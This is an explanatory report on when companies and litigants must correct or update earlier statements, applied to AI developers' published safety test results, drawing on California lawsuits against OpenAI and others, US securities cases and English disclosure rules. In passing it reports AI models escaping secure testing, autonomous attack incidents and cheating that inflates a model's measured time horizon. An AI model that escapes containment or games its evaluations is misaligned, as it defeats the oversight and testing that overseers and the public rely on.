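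The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained through unfair competition and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is seeking an injunction too, a court order to change the company's practices. The injunction is probably the most useful remedy for someone relying on an old safety claim, because it could require the company to correct a misleading page that a fine would leave online. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

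### The nonprofits' case against five developers

Four days before the state sued, four nonprofits filed a case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on the same statute as the state's first claim. But while California says OpenAI made its testing sound safer than it was, the nonprofits say the developers have been "frank" about the dangers and are going ahead anyway.

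The nonprofits devote much of their introduction to the developers' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes very badly at about 25%. They also cite a document that Anthropic filed on 10 November for its planned sale of shares, in which the company warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits argue that the developers don't understand their systems, have no reliable way to control them, and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

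The case is therefore only marginally about disclosure. The nonprofits' argument would be stronger if the court accepted all those warnings as accurate. The introduction comes closest to describing a disclosure problem when it recounts how the number of known incidents grew. It cites press reports that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. The last figure is far larger than the 80 in the state's case, but it covers several companies and may use a broader definition. Either way, an early count can quickly go out of date, and a developer that publishes one should give the date and define what it counted.

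The nonprofits want an injunction. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* carries a headline describing the aim as freezing the companies' models. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade report relaying a MediaPost article, describes a demand to suspend further development. An order that only stopped the release of new models would be much narrower.

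Either order would be difficult to obtain. California voters tightened the Unfair Competition Law in 2004, so a private plaintiff must now show that it lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits may be able to meet that requirement. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it diverted staff time or other resources, not counting those spent preparing the lawsuit, to counter a practice that threatened its mission. Even if the nonprofits can sue, California judges can refuse an injunction that would require the court to settle complex policy questions, and a halt to AI development would raise many such questions.

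A narrower private case might do better. A customer who paid for a model because of a false safety result could claim to have lost money, and could ask for a corrected result instead of a halt to the industry. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's own penalty, but a customer suing under the Unfair Competition Law wouldn't be asking for it. It is debatable whether the customer could use a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was "unlawful". No court is known to have ruled on the nonprofits' claims.

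### Other authorities

Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday announced in his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state had joined a coalition of 15 states seeking transparency and accountability over the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is also examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026. An inquiry can uncover internal records that a watchdog group could never obtain, though it is not an accusation.

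### How many of the allegations concern updating?

The disputes contain five main allegations. None is mainly about a failure to update, although two could turn out to involve one.

| Allegation | Category | Possible link to updating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards that OpenAI's framework required | Wrong when made, if OpenAI's claim to have complied was false | OpenAI may have needed to update its framework |
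| System cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra omitted risk tiers | Never disclosed | None |
| OpenAI misled the public about monitoring and secure testing | Wrong when made | The assurances may have been true at first |
| OpenAI withheld details of incidents from the Attorney General | Never disclosed | None |
| Five developers are building systems they cannot control | About conduct, not disclosure | None |

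Nobody in these disputes has accused a developer of leaving a specific evaluation result online after learning that it no longer held. Of the disputes that may be relevant, the one over GPT-5.3-Codex concerns the wording of a policy, and California's case concerns general assurances about how OpenAI runs its tests.

This doesn't show that developers keep their results up to date. Anyone reading a system card can see that a risk tier is missing, but an outsider usually needs internal records to find out that the developer has a newer result than the one it published. Watchdogs also have little reason to look for newer results under SB 53, because the law doesn't expressly require developers to revise a score when the model hasn't changed.

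California's case could still become partly about whether OpenAI updated its assurances. To show that they stopped being true, the state would need to know the date staff learned of each escape and what the company was still telling the public at the time. The incident details OpenAI is allegedly withholding would probably include those dates.

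## When must a company correct or update its statements to investors?

American companies must correct a statement to investors that was wrong when they made it. Appeals courts disagree about whether companies must also update a statement that later events have made outdated. The leading cases involve products such as diesel engines, a film camera and medical tests, but they raise the same problem as an old AI safety score because the company learned bad news after making its statement.

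Investors usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to Judge Kanne (1995) in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc*, they must prove that the company misstated or left out a material fact in connection with a purchase or sale of securities, and that it did so with "scienter", which roughly means that it knew it was misleading people or was reckless about it. They must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. A developer that doesn't know about a bug in its test, and wasn't reckless, has therefore not committed fraud.

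### Silence and half-truths

A company can often stay silent about bad news, even if investors would very much want to know it. The Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016, a United Nations agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell 41%.

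The Court held unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b) doesn't cover a "pure omission", where a company says nothing about a subject. The rule does cover half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because they leave out a qualifying fact. It forbids omitting facts needed to keep "the statements made" from being misleading, so an investor must identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

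METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate how the distinction between pure omissions and half-truths might apply to a safety evaluation. A developer that never mentioned the model's time horizon to investors would have made a pure omission. If it told them that the horizon was 11.3 hours, but not that the figure rises to 71 hours or more under other ways of counting cheating, investors could argue that this was a half-truth, but they might not win. Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* notes that the Court gave no guidance on when a half-truth is misleading.

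The ruling restricts private lawsuits under one rule. SEC rules separately require listed companies to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue, and the SEC can still act against a company that doesn't.

### Where the appeal courts divide

Polaroid launched an instant film camera called Polavision in 1978, and sales were far below its forecasts. Its quarterly report that November mentioned "substantial expenses" from the product. Later that month, Polaroid told its Austrian supplier to halt production. In February 1979, it disclosed more about Polavision's poor results, and its shares soon fell by about 20%. A jury sided with investors. The full First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, reversed the verdict because the statement about expenses was true in November and stayed true.

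In *Backman v. Polaroid Corporation* (1990), Judge Aldrich, writing for the majority, thought it obvious that a company must correct a statement it discovers was misleading when made. He was more cautious about a duty to update, writing that in special circumstances a statement may have "a forward intent and connotation" that people can be expected to rely on, and the company may then have to disclose a change. He didn't settle how long such a duty would last.

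Judge Bownes, who dissented from Aldrich's opinion, quoted an earlier ruling that a company must revise a statement while the statement remains "alive". "Alive" describes a system card better than an old quarterly report, because the developer keeps the card online for customers still choosing the model. But even Bownes agreed that companies needn't update accurate statements about the past, and a test score is usually such a statement.

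The Second Circuit, which covers New York, went further. Time Warner had more than $10 billion of debt after a merger and spoke hopefully of finding "strategic partners" to invest in it. The talks went badly, and in June 1991 the company proposed raising the money from its own shareholders instead. Its shares fell from $117 to $94 in a week. In *In re Time Warner Inc. Securities Litigation* (1993), Judge Newman accepted that a company may have to update an opinion or projection that events have made misleading, but found Time Warner's optimism too vague to create that duty, because no named executive had said that deals were likely or would come by a certain date.

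Newman let the investors proceed with a different claim. Time Warner had promoted one solution to its debt while allegedly giving serious thought to another that would hurt shareholders. Its silence about the second plan could have made its statements about the first misleading. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it told investors that a new safeguard would fix a dangerous flaw while it was seriously considering withdrawing the model.

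The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, rejects a duty to update projections. In *Stransky*, an investor alleged that Cummins had rushed out redesigned diesel engines to meet new emissions standards and relied too much on tests of prototypes instead of the final product. (An AI developer takes a similar risk when it tests a near-final model and releases a later version.) According to the complaint, warranty payments in each of the first four months of 1989 were more than 50% higher than in the same months of the previous two years. In April, Cummins said the engines were "coming down on their cost curves".

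Kanne wrote that a company must correct a statement about past or present facts within a reasonable time if it discovers that the statement was wrong. He sent the case back to the lower court, partly because "cost curves" might have included warranty costs. But he saw no duty to update a projection that turned out badly. He reasoned that Rule 10b-5 concerns the circumstances in which statements "were made", so it doesn't cover what happens afterward. A developer could make much the same argument from the wording of SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

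Kanne didn't decide whether a company must update a statement of its intentions, which could matter for a promise to retest a model every month. Congress didn't resolve the disagreement when it reformed securities lawsuits later in 1995. Mendelsohn and Brush explain in *Duties to Correct and Update* that the reform act imposes no duty to update, but that courts and commentators disagree about how far its protection for forward-looking statements overrides the duties judges had already recognised.

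### Abbott's warning letter

The Seventh Circuit returned to the question in a case about Abbott Laboratories, whose diagnostics division made medical tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found problems with the division's quality control year after year, and until 1999 it accepted Abbott's promises to improve.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March 1999 | Abbott files its annual report for 1998 |
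| 17 March | The FDA sends a letter demanding compliance and threatening severe consequences |
| April | The chief executive, Miles White, speaks optimistically about diagnostics at the shareholders' meeting |
| June | Bloomberg News reveals the letter, and the share price doesn't move |
| By September | The FDA is insisting on substantial penalties and changes to how Abbott works |
| 29 September | Abbott announces the FDA's position and settlement talks, and its shares fall from $40 to $37.50 the next business day |
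| 2 November | Abbott agrees to stop selling 125 products until quality improves and to pay $100 million, and its shares fall another $3.50 the next business day |

Investors first sued Abbott on 20 October 1999, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. People who had bought shares between 17 March and 2 November said Abbott should have told them about the dispute sooner. They argued that the annual report had to disclose known uncertainties that could affect revenue, and that the FDA's demands were one such uncertainty.

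In *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories*, Judge Easterbrook (2001) assumed that the investors were right about what an annual report must contain. But Abbott had filed its report on 9 March, eight days before the FDA wrote the letter, so the report could not have mentioned it. The investors replied that Abbott had a duty to correct the report. Easterbrook answered that nothing in the report had been incorrect when Abbott filed it.

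He gave two examples. If the report had put Abbott's 1998 income at $500 million when it was $400 million, Abbott would have had to fix the error. If it had projected $125 million for the first quarter of 1999 and the company then earned $100 million, Abbott would have had nothing to correct, since a projection isn't false just because the results turn out differently.

Easterbrook insisted on this distinction because American companies report periodically. A company's annual report describes it around the time of filing, and quarterly reports update only some of the contents. If judges required a company to revise its annual report whenever something important happened, they would create a system of continuous disclosure that neither Congress nor the SEC had adopted. The court affirmed the dismissal of the case on 17 October 2001.

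### How closely does a later safety test resemble the letter?

Suppose a developer publishes a system card on 9 March and gets a much worse result from a new test on 17 March. If the developer gave the model a new tool between those dates, the case is very similar to Abbott's. The card was right when it was published and the situation changed afterward, so under *Gallagher* the developer would not have to update it.

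But a new test often reveals something that was already true. If testers using better prompts find on 17 March that the model can carry out a serious cyberattack, it could probably already do so on 9 March. A statement in the card that it couldn't would then look more like the misstated income for 1998. This also fits Kanne's description of the duty to correct. So *Gallagher* may protect developers less than it first appears to.

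The table shows how these cases might apply if the statements were material to investors:

| Statement in a system card | What the developer learns | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "The model solved 10% of the tasks" | A bug hid successes, and the true figure was 30% | Duty to correct |
| "The model solved 10% of the tasks" | It solves 30% with better prompts | No duty, if the card described the original test fairly |
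| "The model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack" | Better prompts show that it always could | Probably a duty to correct |
| "We expect the model to stay below our High threshold this year" | New tools take it above the threshold | Possibly a duty to update in the First and Second Circuits, but not in the Seventh |

The argument from periodic reporting is also weaker for AI. Abbott's shareholders knew that another annual report was coming, but a developer may never replace a system card if it leaves the model unchanged. People also use the card to decide whether to buy the product, and securities law is stricter about documents used that way. Easterbrook explains that a prospectus for new shares must be accurate whenever the company uses it to sell them, not just on the day the company files it. If the prospectus relies on an annual report, the company updates the information in an addendum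 and leaves the original report intact. A similar rule for system cards would require them to be accurate for as long as the developer sells the model.

### What counts as material

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this test to a company that had repeatedly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. Because the merger was uncertain, the Court said judges should weigh both the probability of an uncertain event and its magnitude for the company.

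Imagine a developer worth $200 billion that reruns a hacking test and gets an alarming result. If there is a 5% chance that a regulator will make it withdraw the model, at a cost of $40 billion, the expected loss is 5% of $40 billion, or $2 billion. That is 1% of the company's value, and many investors would want to know about it. If the only consequence is a certain fine of $1 million, the loss is 0.0005% of its value, and few would care. The result is equally worrying for the public in both cases. (Courts don't apply a fixed percentage, so this only illustrates the reasoning.)

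A fine can be a poor guide to the magnitude of a company's loss, though. Abbott took an accounting charge of $168 million for its fine and worthless inventory, but the two falls in its share price implied a loss of more than $5 billion, about 30 times as much. Neither side had adjusted those falls for movements in the wider market, but investors evidently expected Abbott to lose future sales because of the dispute as well.

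Evidence can be material even if it is statistically weak. *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned Zicam, a cold remedy that made up about 70% of Matrixx's sales. Investors alleged that the company forecast strong growth even though doctors and researchers had told it about more than ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam. Matrixx argued that these reports couldn't be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to explain them.

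The Supreme Court unanimously held that evidence can be material to investors even if it isn't statistically significant, because doctors and regulators sometimes act on such evidence and a reasonable investor might too. It added that a few adverse reports aren't automatically material, because their source, content and context matter. An AI developer therefore couldn't dismiss a worse result from rerunning a safety test merely by saying that the change was within the test's margin of error, although a small change on an unimportant test would probably still be immaterial.

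General assurances about safety rarely qualify. In the Second Circuit's *Ohio Carpenters Pension Fund v. Norfolk Southern Corp* (2026), investors sued a railway company over offering documents for its bonds after one of its trains carrying hazardous materials crashed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. They objected to seven statements. The court called four of them puffery, including the claim that "[s]afety is a way of life at Norfolk Southern", and said they would be puffery even if the company had known they were false. The investors hadn't shown the other three were untrue. For example, the company had correctly said that its board had a safety committee.

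The judges also found no "freestanding duty" to tell investors more about safety practices. Their order isn't binding precedent, and Law360 reported in March 2026 that investors in a separate Norfolk Southern case in Georgia were seeking to bring a class action. But the reasoning gives companies an unfortunate incentive to be vague, because a developer that publishes a precise hacking score takes more legal risk than one that says it is "committed to safety". SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to summarise their test results.

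### Continuous disclosure in Australia

Australia has the kind of system that Easterbrook refused to create. The Australian Securities Exchange's Listing Rule 3.1 requires a listed company to tell the exchange immediately once it becomes aware of information that a reasonable person would expect to have a material effect on the price or value of its securities. The Corporations Act gives the rule legal force. A company can ask for a short trading halt while it prepares an announcement.

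A company counts as aware of information if one of its officers has come across it, or reasonably ought to have, in the course of their duties. This rule would make it risky for an AI developer to keep a bad test result from its executives, but it would not require anyone to run the test.

Australian companies can withhold some information, such as incomplete negotiations, as long as it stays confidential and a reasonable person wouldn't expect them to disclose it. Under these rules, Abbott might have been able to keep its settlement talks private for a time. It might not have had to disclose the letter either, because the share price didn't react when Bloomberg revealed it. The FDA's tougher demands are more likely to have required disclosure, but Abbott announced those in September, so continuous disclosure might have brought the news forward by only a few weeks.

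The American Law Institute proposed a similar system for the United States in 1978, and an SEC advisory committee did so in 1996, but neither proposal had become law by the time of *Gallagher*. Companies' main objection to constant updating is that fear of liability could discourage them from saying anything, which also worried business groups in the Polaroid case. Australia's rule partly avoids this problem because a company can't escape the duty by staying silent.

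### Which developers and which victims?

Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed in the United States, so they must file periodic reports. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in January 2026 in Hong Kong, where listed companies must disclose price-sensitive inside information as soon as reasonably practicable. Anthropic has filed a document for a planned share sale, according to the nonprofits suing it in California. OpenAI has raised money by selling stakes privately, and Rule 10b-5 also covers private sales.

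The rules are strictest when a company is selling shares to the public. If Anthropic got a materially worse safety result between filing its offering document and selling the shares, it would have to tell buyers. Section 11 of the Securities Act also lets buyers sue over the omission of a material fact that the registration statement had to include, which Rule 10b-5(b) does not. Mendelsohn and Brush note that the 1995 act's protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover initial public offerings.

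But the same dangerous result could be material for Anthropic and immaterial for Alphabet, because Alphabet earns most of its money from other businesses. Investors who sue must also show that the deception caused their losses. Jones Day's *Second Circuit Holds that Delayed, Market-Tracking Stock Drop Dooms Loss Causation* (2026) describes a claim that a drug company had misled investors about what the FDA had approved. The Second Circuit dismissed the claim in June because the share price fell late and in line with the wider market.

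A hospital hacked by criminals with a model's help could not sue under Rule 10b-5 unless it had bought or sold the developer's securities. Even shareholders might have no loss to sue over, because a model that is much better at hacking than its system card indicated may also be better at programming, so the correction could raise the developer's share price.

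## What do courts do when a party to a lawsuit discloses late or incompletely?

An American federal court will usually stop a party from using evidence that it should have disclosed earlier. English courts can do the same, and one reduced a damages award after an anonymous package showed that the claimant had largely recovered. An applicant who deceives the American patent office can lose the whole patent. The duty to revise an earlier statement is clearer in litigation than in securities law, where appeals courts still disagree about whether it exists.

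### A written duty to supplement

Before a federal trial, each side must give the other its main evidence, including reports from its expert witnesses. If a party learns that a disclosure "is incomplete or incorrect" in some material respect, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(e) requires it to "supplement or correct" the disclosure in a timely manner, unless the other side already has the information (as quoted in *EQT Production Company v. Magnum Hunter Production, Inc*, Eastern District of Kentucky, 2017).

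Rule 26(e) is written in the present tense and applies when a disclosure is faulty now, so it can work as a duty to correct, update or supplement. This wording avoids the argument under SB 53 over whether leaving a false result online counts as "making" a statement.

Tennessee's state courts have a narrower rule than the federal one. Under *Rule 26.05*, a party whose answer was complete when made generally has no duty to add what it learns later. The exceptions include changes to the list of witnesses, answers that were wrong when made, and cases where silence about a later change would amount to knowing concealment. A company that got a worse hacking score after answering a question about its tests would have to supplement its answer under the federal rule if the score was material, but in Tennessee its opponent might have to prove knowing concealment.

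The federal duty starts when a party "learns" of a fault in its disclosure. A Texas federal court order on FindLaw cites authority that this includes faults the party should have been aware of, so a developer couldn't avoid the duty by leaving a test log unread. Rule 26(e) doesn't require anyone to run a new test, but under Rule 34 the other side can ask to inspect and test relevant things in its opponent's possession.

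"Timely" doesn't mean a fixed number of days. The same order cites a Louisiana decision under which timeliness depends on the court's own schedule, because the deadlines would otherwise be a "paper tiger". Changes to an expert's report are normally due at least 30 days before trial. The EU's Code of Practice also sets no fixed number of days. It gives developers "a reasonable amount of time" to finish an update, but there is no trial date to show when that time has run out.

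The exception for information the other side already has makes sense when both sides have lawyers tracking every document, but it would work badly for a system card. A customer who reads the card in October may not have seen a correction the developer posted on its blog in August.

### Excluding the evidence

Under Rule 37(c)(1) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a party that fails to disclose or supplement information can't use that information at a hearing or trial, unless the failure was "substantially justified or is harmless". The judge can also order the party to pay the costs of the failure, tell the jury about it, or impose other sanctions.

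A dispute over a winter boot shows how severe exclusion can be. Molly Strong invented the boot, called the Yeti, and shared her designs in confidence with Deckers, the maker of Teva sandals. After talks about a deal collapsed, she and her company sued Deckers for using their trade secrets, and their economist calculated the damages. Deckers named its own damages expert in August 1997 but didn't hand over his report until February 1999, 28 days before trial. It said it planned to use him only to rebut the economist.

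The trial judge in *Molly v. Deckers Outdoor Corp* barred Deckers's expert from testifying because Deckers had disclosed late, and the jury awarded almost $2 million against the company. Judge Fletcher (2001) upheld the exclusion for the Ninth Circuit. She accepted that the exclusion may have made the damages figures almost impossible to rebut. But the trial judge didn't have to find that Deckers had acted in bad faith, because the sanction was less severe than dismissal. To avoid exclusion, a party that discloses late must show that its failure was justified or harmless.

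The Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia, Maryland and the Carolinas, gives judges five factors for deciding whether either exception applies. The factors come from *Southern States Rack and Fixture v. Sherwin-Williams* (2003). The trial judge in that case excluded a late opinion from the plaintiff's expert, the jury found for Sherwin-Williams, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed.

Suppose a hospital sues a developer because criminals used its model to break into the hospital's computers. Three weeks before trial, the developer produces a new test in which its safeguards blocked 99% of similar attacks. The five factors would raise these questions:

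| Factor | Question in the hospital's case |
|---|---|
| Surprise to the other side | Did the hospital know that a new test was coming? |
| Ability to cure the surprise | Can it question the testers and try the test itself in three weeks? |
| Disruption of the trial | Would the judge have to postpone? |
| Importance of the evidence | How much does the defence depend on the 99%? |
| Explanation for the delay | Could the developer have run the test a year earlier? |

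The importance of late evidence can weigh for or against excluding it. If the 99% figure could decide the case, excluding it would badly hurt the developer, but the hospital would also have had an especially strong reason to want it early.

In *Brown v. Wal-Mart*, cashiers in California sued because the company hadn't given them seats. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Sanctions* (2018) gives the deadline for disclosing facts as 31 December 2017. According to Zapproved, a company that sells software for managing legal evidence, Wal-Mart's experts relied on 650 hours of video and 357,450 productivity reports that the cashiers received late. The judge found the delay neither justified nor harmless.

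A party also cannot use a supplement to repair weak work after its opponent has found the flaws. Drivers suing the trucking company Werner Enterprises filed a revised expert report after Werner exposed serious problems in the original method. The *Petrone v. Werner Enterprises Order* (2023) recounts Judge Strom's view that nothing had stopped the expert from noticing the problems himself. Judge Strom found the late report neither justified nor harmless. The report was the drivers' only evidence of damages, and the dispute over excluding it went through two appeals.

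That approach is fair to an opponent who has prepared for trial, but it would be a bad rule for published safety results. If outsiders find a bug in a developer's hacking test, the public needs the corrected score even if the developer should have caught the bug.

### Is exclusion too harsh?

The main objection to excluding evidence is that a party can lose a case it deserved to win because its lawyers missed a deadline. The court also decides with less information. Defenders of exclusion answer that without a firm sanction, parties would hold evidence back until their opponents had no time to respond. In *Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC v. NTE Carolinas II, LLC et al* (2022), the Western District of North Carolina said the disclosure rules are meant to allow adequate preparation and avoid unfair surprise.

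Courts soften the rule in several ways. In the Ninth Circuit, if excluding evidence would end the whole case, the judge must consider whether the party was at fault and whether a lighter sanction would be enough. An opinion on FindLaw raises this concern about a plaintiff named Torrez, whose claims could have failed entirely. Even so, the Ninth Circuit (2021) cited the Yeti case when it upheld the exclusion of experts in another dispute.

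Judges can also be lenient when a rule is unclear. Deborah Goodman sued Staples over an injury and relied on doctors who had treated her. Treating doctors don't usually have to write expert reports, but hers had also formed opinions for the lawsuit. Judge Silverman (2011) held that they needed reports for those opinions, but let her supply them because the law had been unsettled. A developer could reasonably ask for similar treatment in the first years of a new duty to correct.

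Courts can sometimes remedy late disclosure by allowing more time instead of excluding the evidence. Sidley's *Dickerson v. US Department of Veterans Affairs* describes a Texas case in which Judge Rosenthal considered whether postponing the trial could cure any harm from late supplements, and allowed them. In an English injury case on BAILII, late video evidence substantially reduced the claimant's award for care, and its lateness became an issue when the courts decided who should pay the legal costs. Admitting late evidence and dealing with the delay through costs seems better suited to safety results than exclusion, because the decision-maker can use the information and someone still pays for the delay.

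A more serious problem is that exclusion only hurts a party that wants to use the evidence. Deckers wanted its expert to testify, but a developer that hides an alarming hacking result would want it kept out of the trial. The committee that drafted the 1993 version of Rule 37 recognised this problem in its notes and pointed to the other sanctions. For example, a judge could tell the jury that the developer had concealed the result, or instruct it to accept that the model could carry out the attack. Either sanction would give developers a much stronger reason to disclose bad results.

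### The continuing duty in England

In England, Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules requires a party giving standard disclosure to make a reasonable search for documents and disclose those that harm its case as well as those that help it. The duty lasts until the proceedings end, so a party that learns of another relevant document must tell every other party immediately.

A party can't rely on a document it failed to disclose unless the court gives permission. Parties must also certify that, to the best of their knowledge, they have carried out their duty to disclose, and anyone who falsely certifies this without honestly believing it can face proceedings for contempt of court. Requiring a personal signature might also help with AI safety results, because an engineer or executive would have to think about whether the statement was true before signing it.

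The courts are reluctant to throw out a case over disclosure, according to the law firm Nelsons' *Disclosure In Civil Litigation*. They more often make an "unless" order, which sets a final deadline and automatically ends the party's case if the party misses it. The barrister Gordon Exall reported in June 2020 that Johnny Depp's libel claim against the publisher of *The Sun* had been struck out because he breached a disclosure order. The judge soon restored the claim, and the trial went ahead the next month.

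The duty goes further when someone challenges a government decision in court. Chambers' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025) says that the parties must identify important documents, including unfavourable ones, and explain their significance, and that they may have to update the court about new developments. OpenAI's one-word explanation for correcting Astra's HealthBench scores, "misconfiguration", would probably not meet that standard.

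### Vernon's recovery

The clearest English authority on information that changes during a case arose from an accident. In August 1982, Katherine Bosley, a nanny, drove a car into a river in South Wales with two of Peter Vernon's daughters inside. He watched the failed attempts to rescue them. Bosley admitted negligence but disputed how far witnessing the accident had caused his later mental illness.

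While that case went on, Vernon's marriage broke down, and he asked a family court to let his other children live with him. He relied on the same psychiatrist and psychologist in both cases. Evidence that he was seriously ill would help his injury claim but hurt his family case. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Vernon v Bosley (No. 2)* (1996), his family solicitors wrote to the experts that "we need to show that his mental health has improved dramatically".

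| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1994 | The experts testify about Vernon's illness in the injury case |
| July 1994 | The evidence in the injury case ends |
| October 1994 | The experts write new reports for the family case |
| 6 January 1995 | The family judge gives judgment after hearing evidence that Vernon has substantially recovered |
| 30 January 1995 | The injury judge, unaware of this, awards him £1,332,231.59 |
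| 29 March 1996 | The Court of Appeal circulates draft judgments cutting the award to about £643,000 plus interest, for other reasons |
| 17 April 1996 | Bosley's barrister receives the family judgments from an anonymous sender |
| 13 December 1996 | After a rehearing, the Court of Appeal reduces the award to £541,493.70 |

Lord Justice Stuart-Smith held that Vernon should have disclosed his recovery before the judge in his injury case gave judgment. *Change in factual basis of case must be disclosed* (Magrath, 1997) reports the ruling that, until judgment, a litigant must not mislead the court by giving evidence known to be untrue or by letting it go on believing something that was once true but no longer is.

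Vernon's barrister argued that actively misleading a court is different from standing by while it makes a mistake. Stuart-Smith accepted the distinction in general. For example, a defence barrister who knows about a client's previous convictions doesn't have to reveal them, but can't suggest the client has good character. Parties in civil cases also don't have to call witnesses who would hurt their case. But Vernon had based his claim on his condition and poor prospects of recovery. The court's mistaken belief came from his own evidence, so he had to correct it.

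Vernon's lawyers had told him the new reports were privileged, meaning he could keep them confidential. Stuart-Smith didn't think the barristers had intended to deceive anyone, but he called their failure to advise disclosure a serious error of judgement. The case summary *Vernon v Bosley (3)* quotes his view that if a client rejects advice to disclose, the barrister usually shouldn't reveal the information but can't keep representing the client.

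Lord Justice Evans dissented. Vernon then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the proceedings had been unfair, but the court rejected the complaint in *Vernon v. the United Kingdom (dec.)* (1999). It found no reason to object to the English judges' view that disclosure rules shouldn't help someone make contradictory claims in two cases at once.

This is a duty to update as well as to correct, because the medical evidence could have been accurate when the experts gave it. The duty is sensibly limited to changes in facts on which a litigant has based his case. By analogy, a developer that justified releasing a model by saying it couldn't carry out a serious cyberattack would have to report a later test showing that it could. The developer might not have to report a small change in an unrelated score.

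The contradictory claims also have a parallel, since a developer may want to tell customers that a model is excellent at finding software flaws while telling a regulator that it poses little risk of hacking. Both statements can be true, but the one to the regulator becomes misleading if the developer shares newer results only with customers.

Even with strict professional duties on both sides, the truth came out only because someone mailed two judgments to Bosley's barrister. By then the judge in the injury case had ruled, and the Court of Appeal had nearly finished with the case.

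### Losing a patent

Patent applicants, like AI developers, deal with officials who can't easily check what they say. American applicants have a duty of candour, which includes disclosing information they know to be material to whether they deserve a patent. If an applicant deliberately breaches this duty, a court can later find "inequitable conduct" and make the whole patent unenforceable.

The leading case involved Abbott, the company whose FDA warning letter led to *Gallagher*. Abbott wanted a patent for a blood-sugar sensor that worked on whole blood without a protective membrane, but one of its earlier patents appeared to describe such a sensor. Abbott told the American patent office that a skilled reader would have understood the earlier patent to require a membrane. But Midpage's *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Co* explains that Abbott had told the European Patent Office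 that the membrane was optional. Abbott didn't show the American office the documents in which it said this.

A trial judge held the new patent unenforceable. In *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Co* (2011), the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, set that finding aside and made inequitable conduct harder to prove. Chief Judge Rader's opinion responded to decades in which courts had sometimes accepted weak evidence of intent. IPBiz (2011) quotes his complaint that gross negligence, or even negligence, had once been enough to show intent.

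Rader required clear and convincing evidence that the applicant knew the information was material and deliberately withheld it. Patently-O's *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company (Fed. Cir. 2011) (en banc)* (2011) explains that the court also stopped judges from using strong evidence of materiality to make up for weak evidence of intent, or the reverse. Information normally counts as material only if the patent office would have refused the claim had it known. Mondaq's *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson & Co* notes an exception for egregious misconduct, such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit.

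The change came partly because applicants were disclosing too much. The penalty for an omission was so severe that they sent examiners large numbers of documents of little value. Accused infringers also had a strong incentive to allege inequitable conduct, and the National Law Review reports that the court was concerned about "rampant overuse" of the doctrine. AI developers might react in the same way to a severe penalty for any omission. A regulator could easily miss an important bad score in a system card with 2,000 pages of raw results.

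Four judges dissented, arguing that the new test for materiality departed from precedent and from the patent office's own disclosure rule, according to the National Law Review. The majority replied that the office's rule was a major cause of the overuse. The dissenters' objection has some merit, because an applicant under the new test can withhold an awkward document and later argue that it wouldn't have changed the decision. Ideally, the examiner would judge that. Abbott still lost under the higher standard when the case went back to the trial judge, who in 2012 again held the patent unenforceable.

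### Removing the benefit

These sanctions share a useful principle, which is that a party shouldn't keep what it gained from a defective disclosure. Deckers lost the testimony it had disclosed late, and Vernon lost damages for an illness from which he had largely recovered. Jones Day's *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011) reports that the Federal Circuit wanted courts to cancel a patent only where misconduct had brought the applicant an unfair benefit. A fixed fine doesn't work this way, because a company can come out ahead if the fine is smaller than its gain. (A later section considers how the principle might apply to AI developers.)

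The benefit can be hard to work out, though. Vernon's award fell by about £790,000 in total, but most of that came from errors the Court of Appeal had already found. The improvement in his health accounted for closer to £100,000, before interest and an arithmetical correction. If a developer corrected a hacking score six months late, someone would have to estimate how many customers had bought the model because of the old score.

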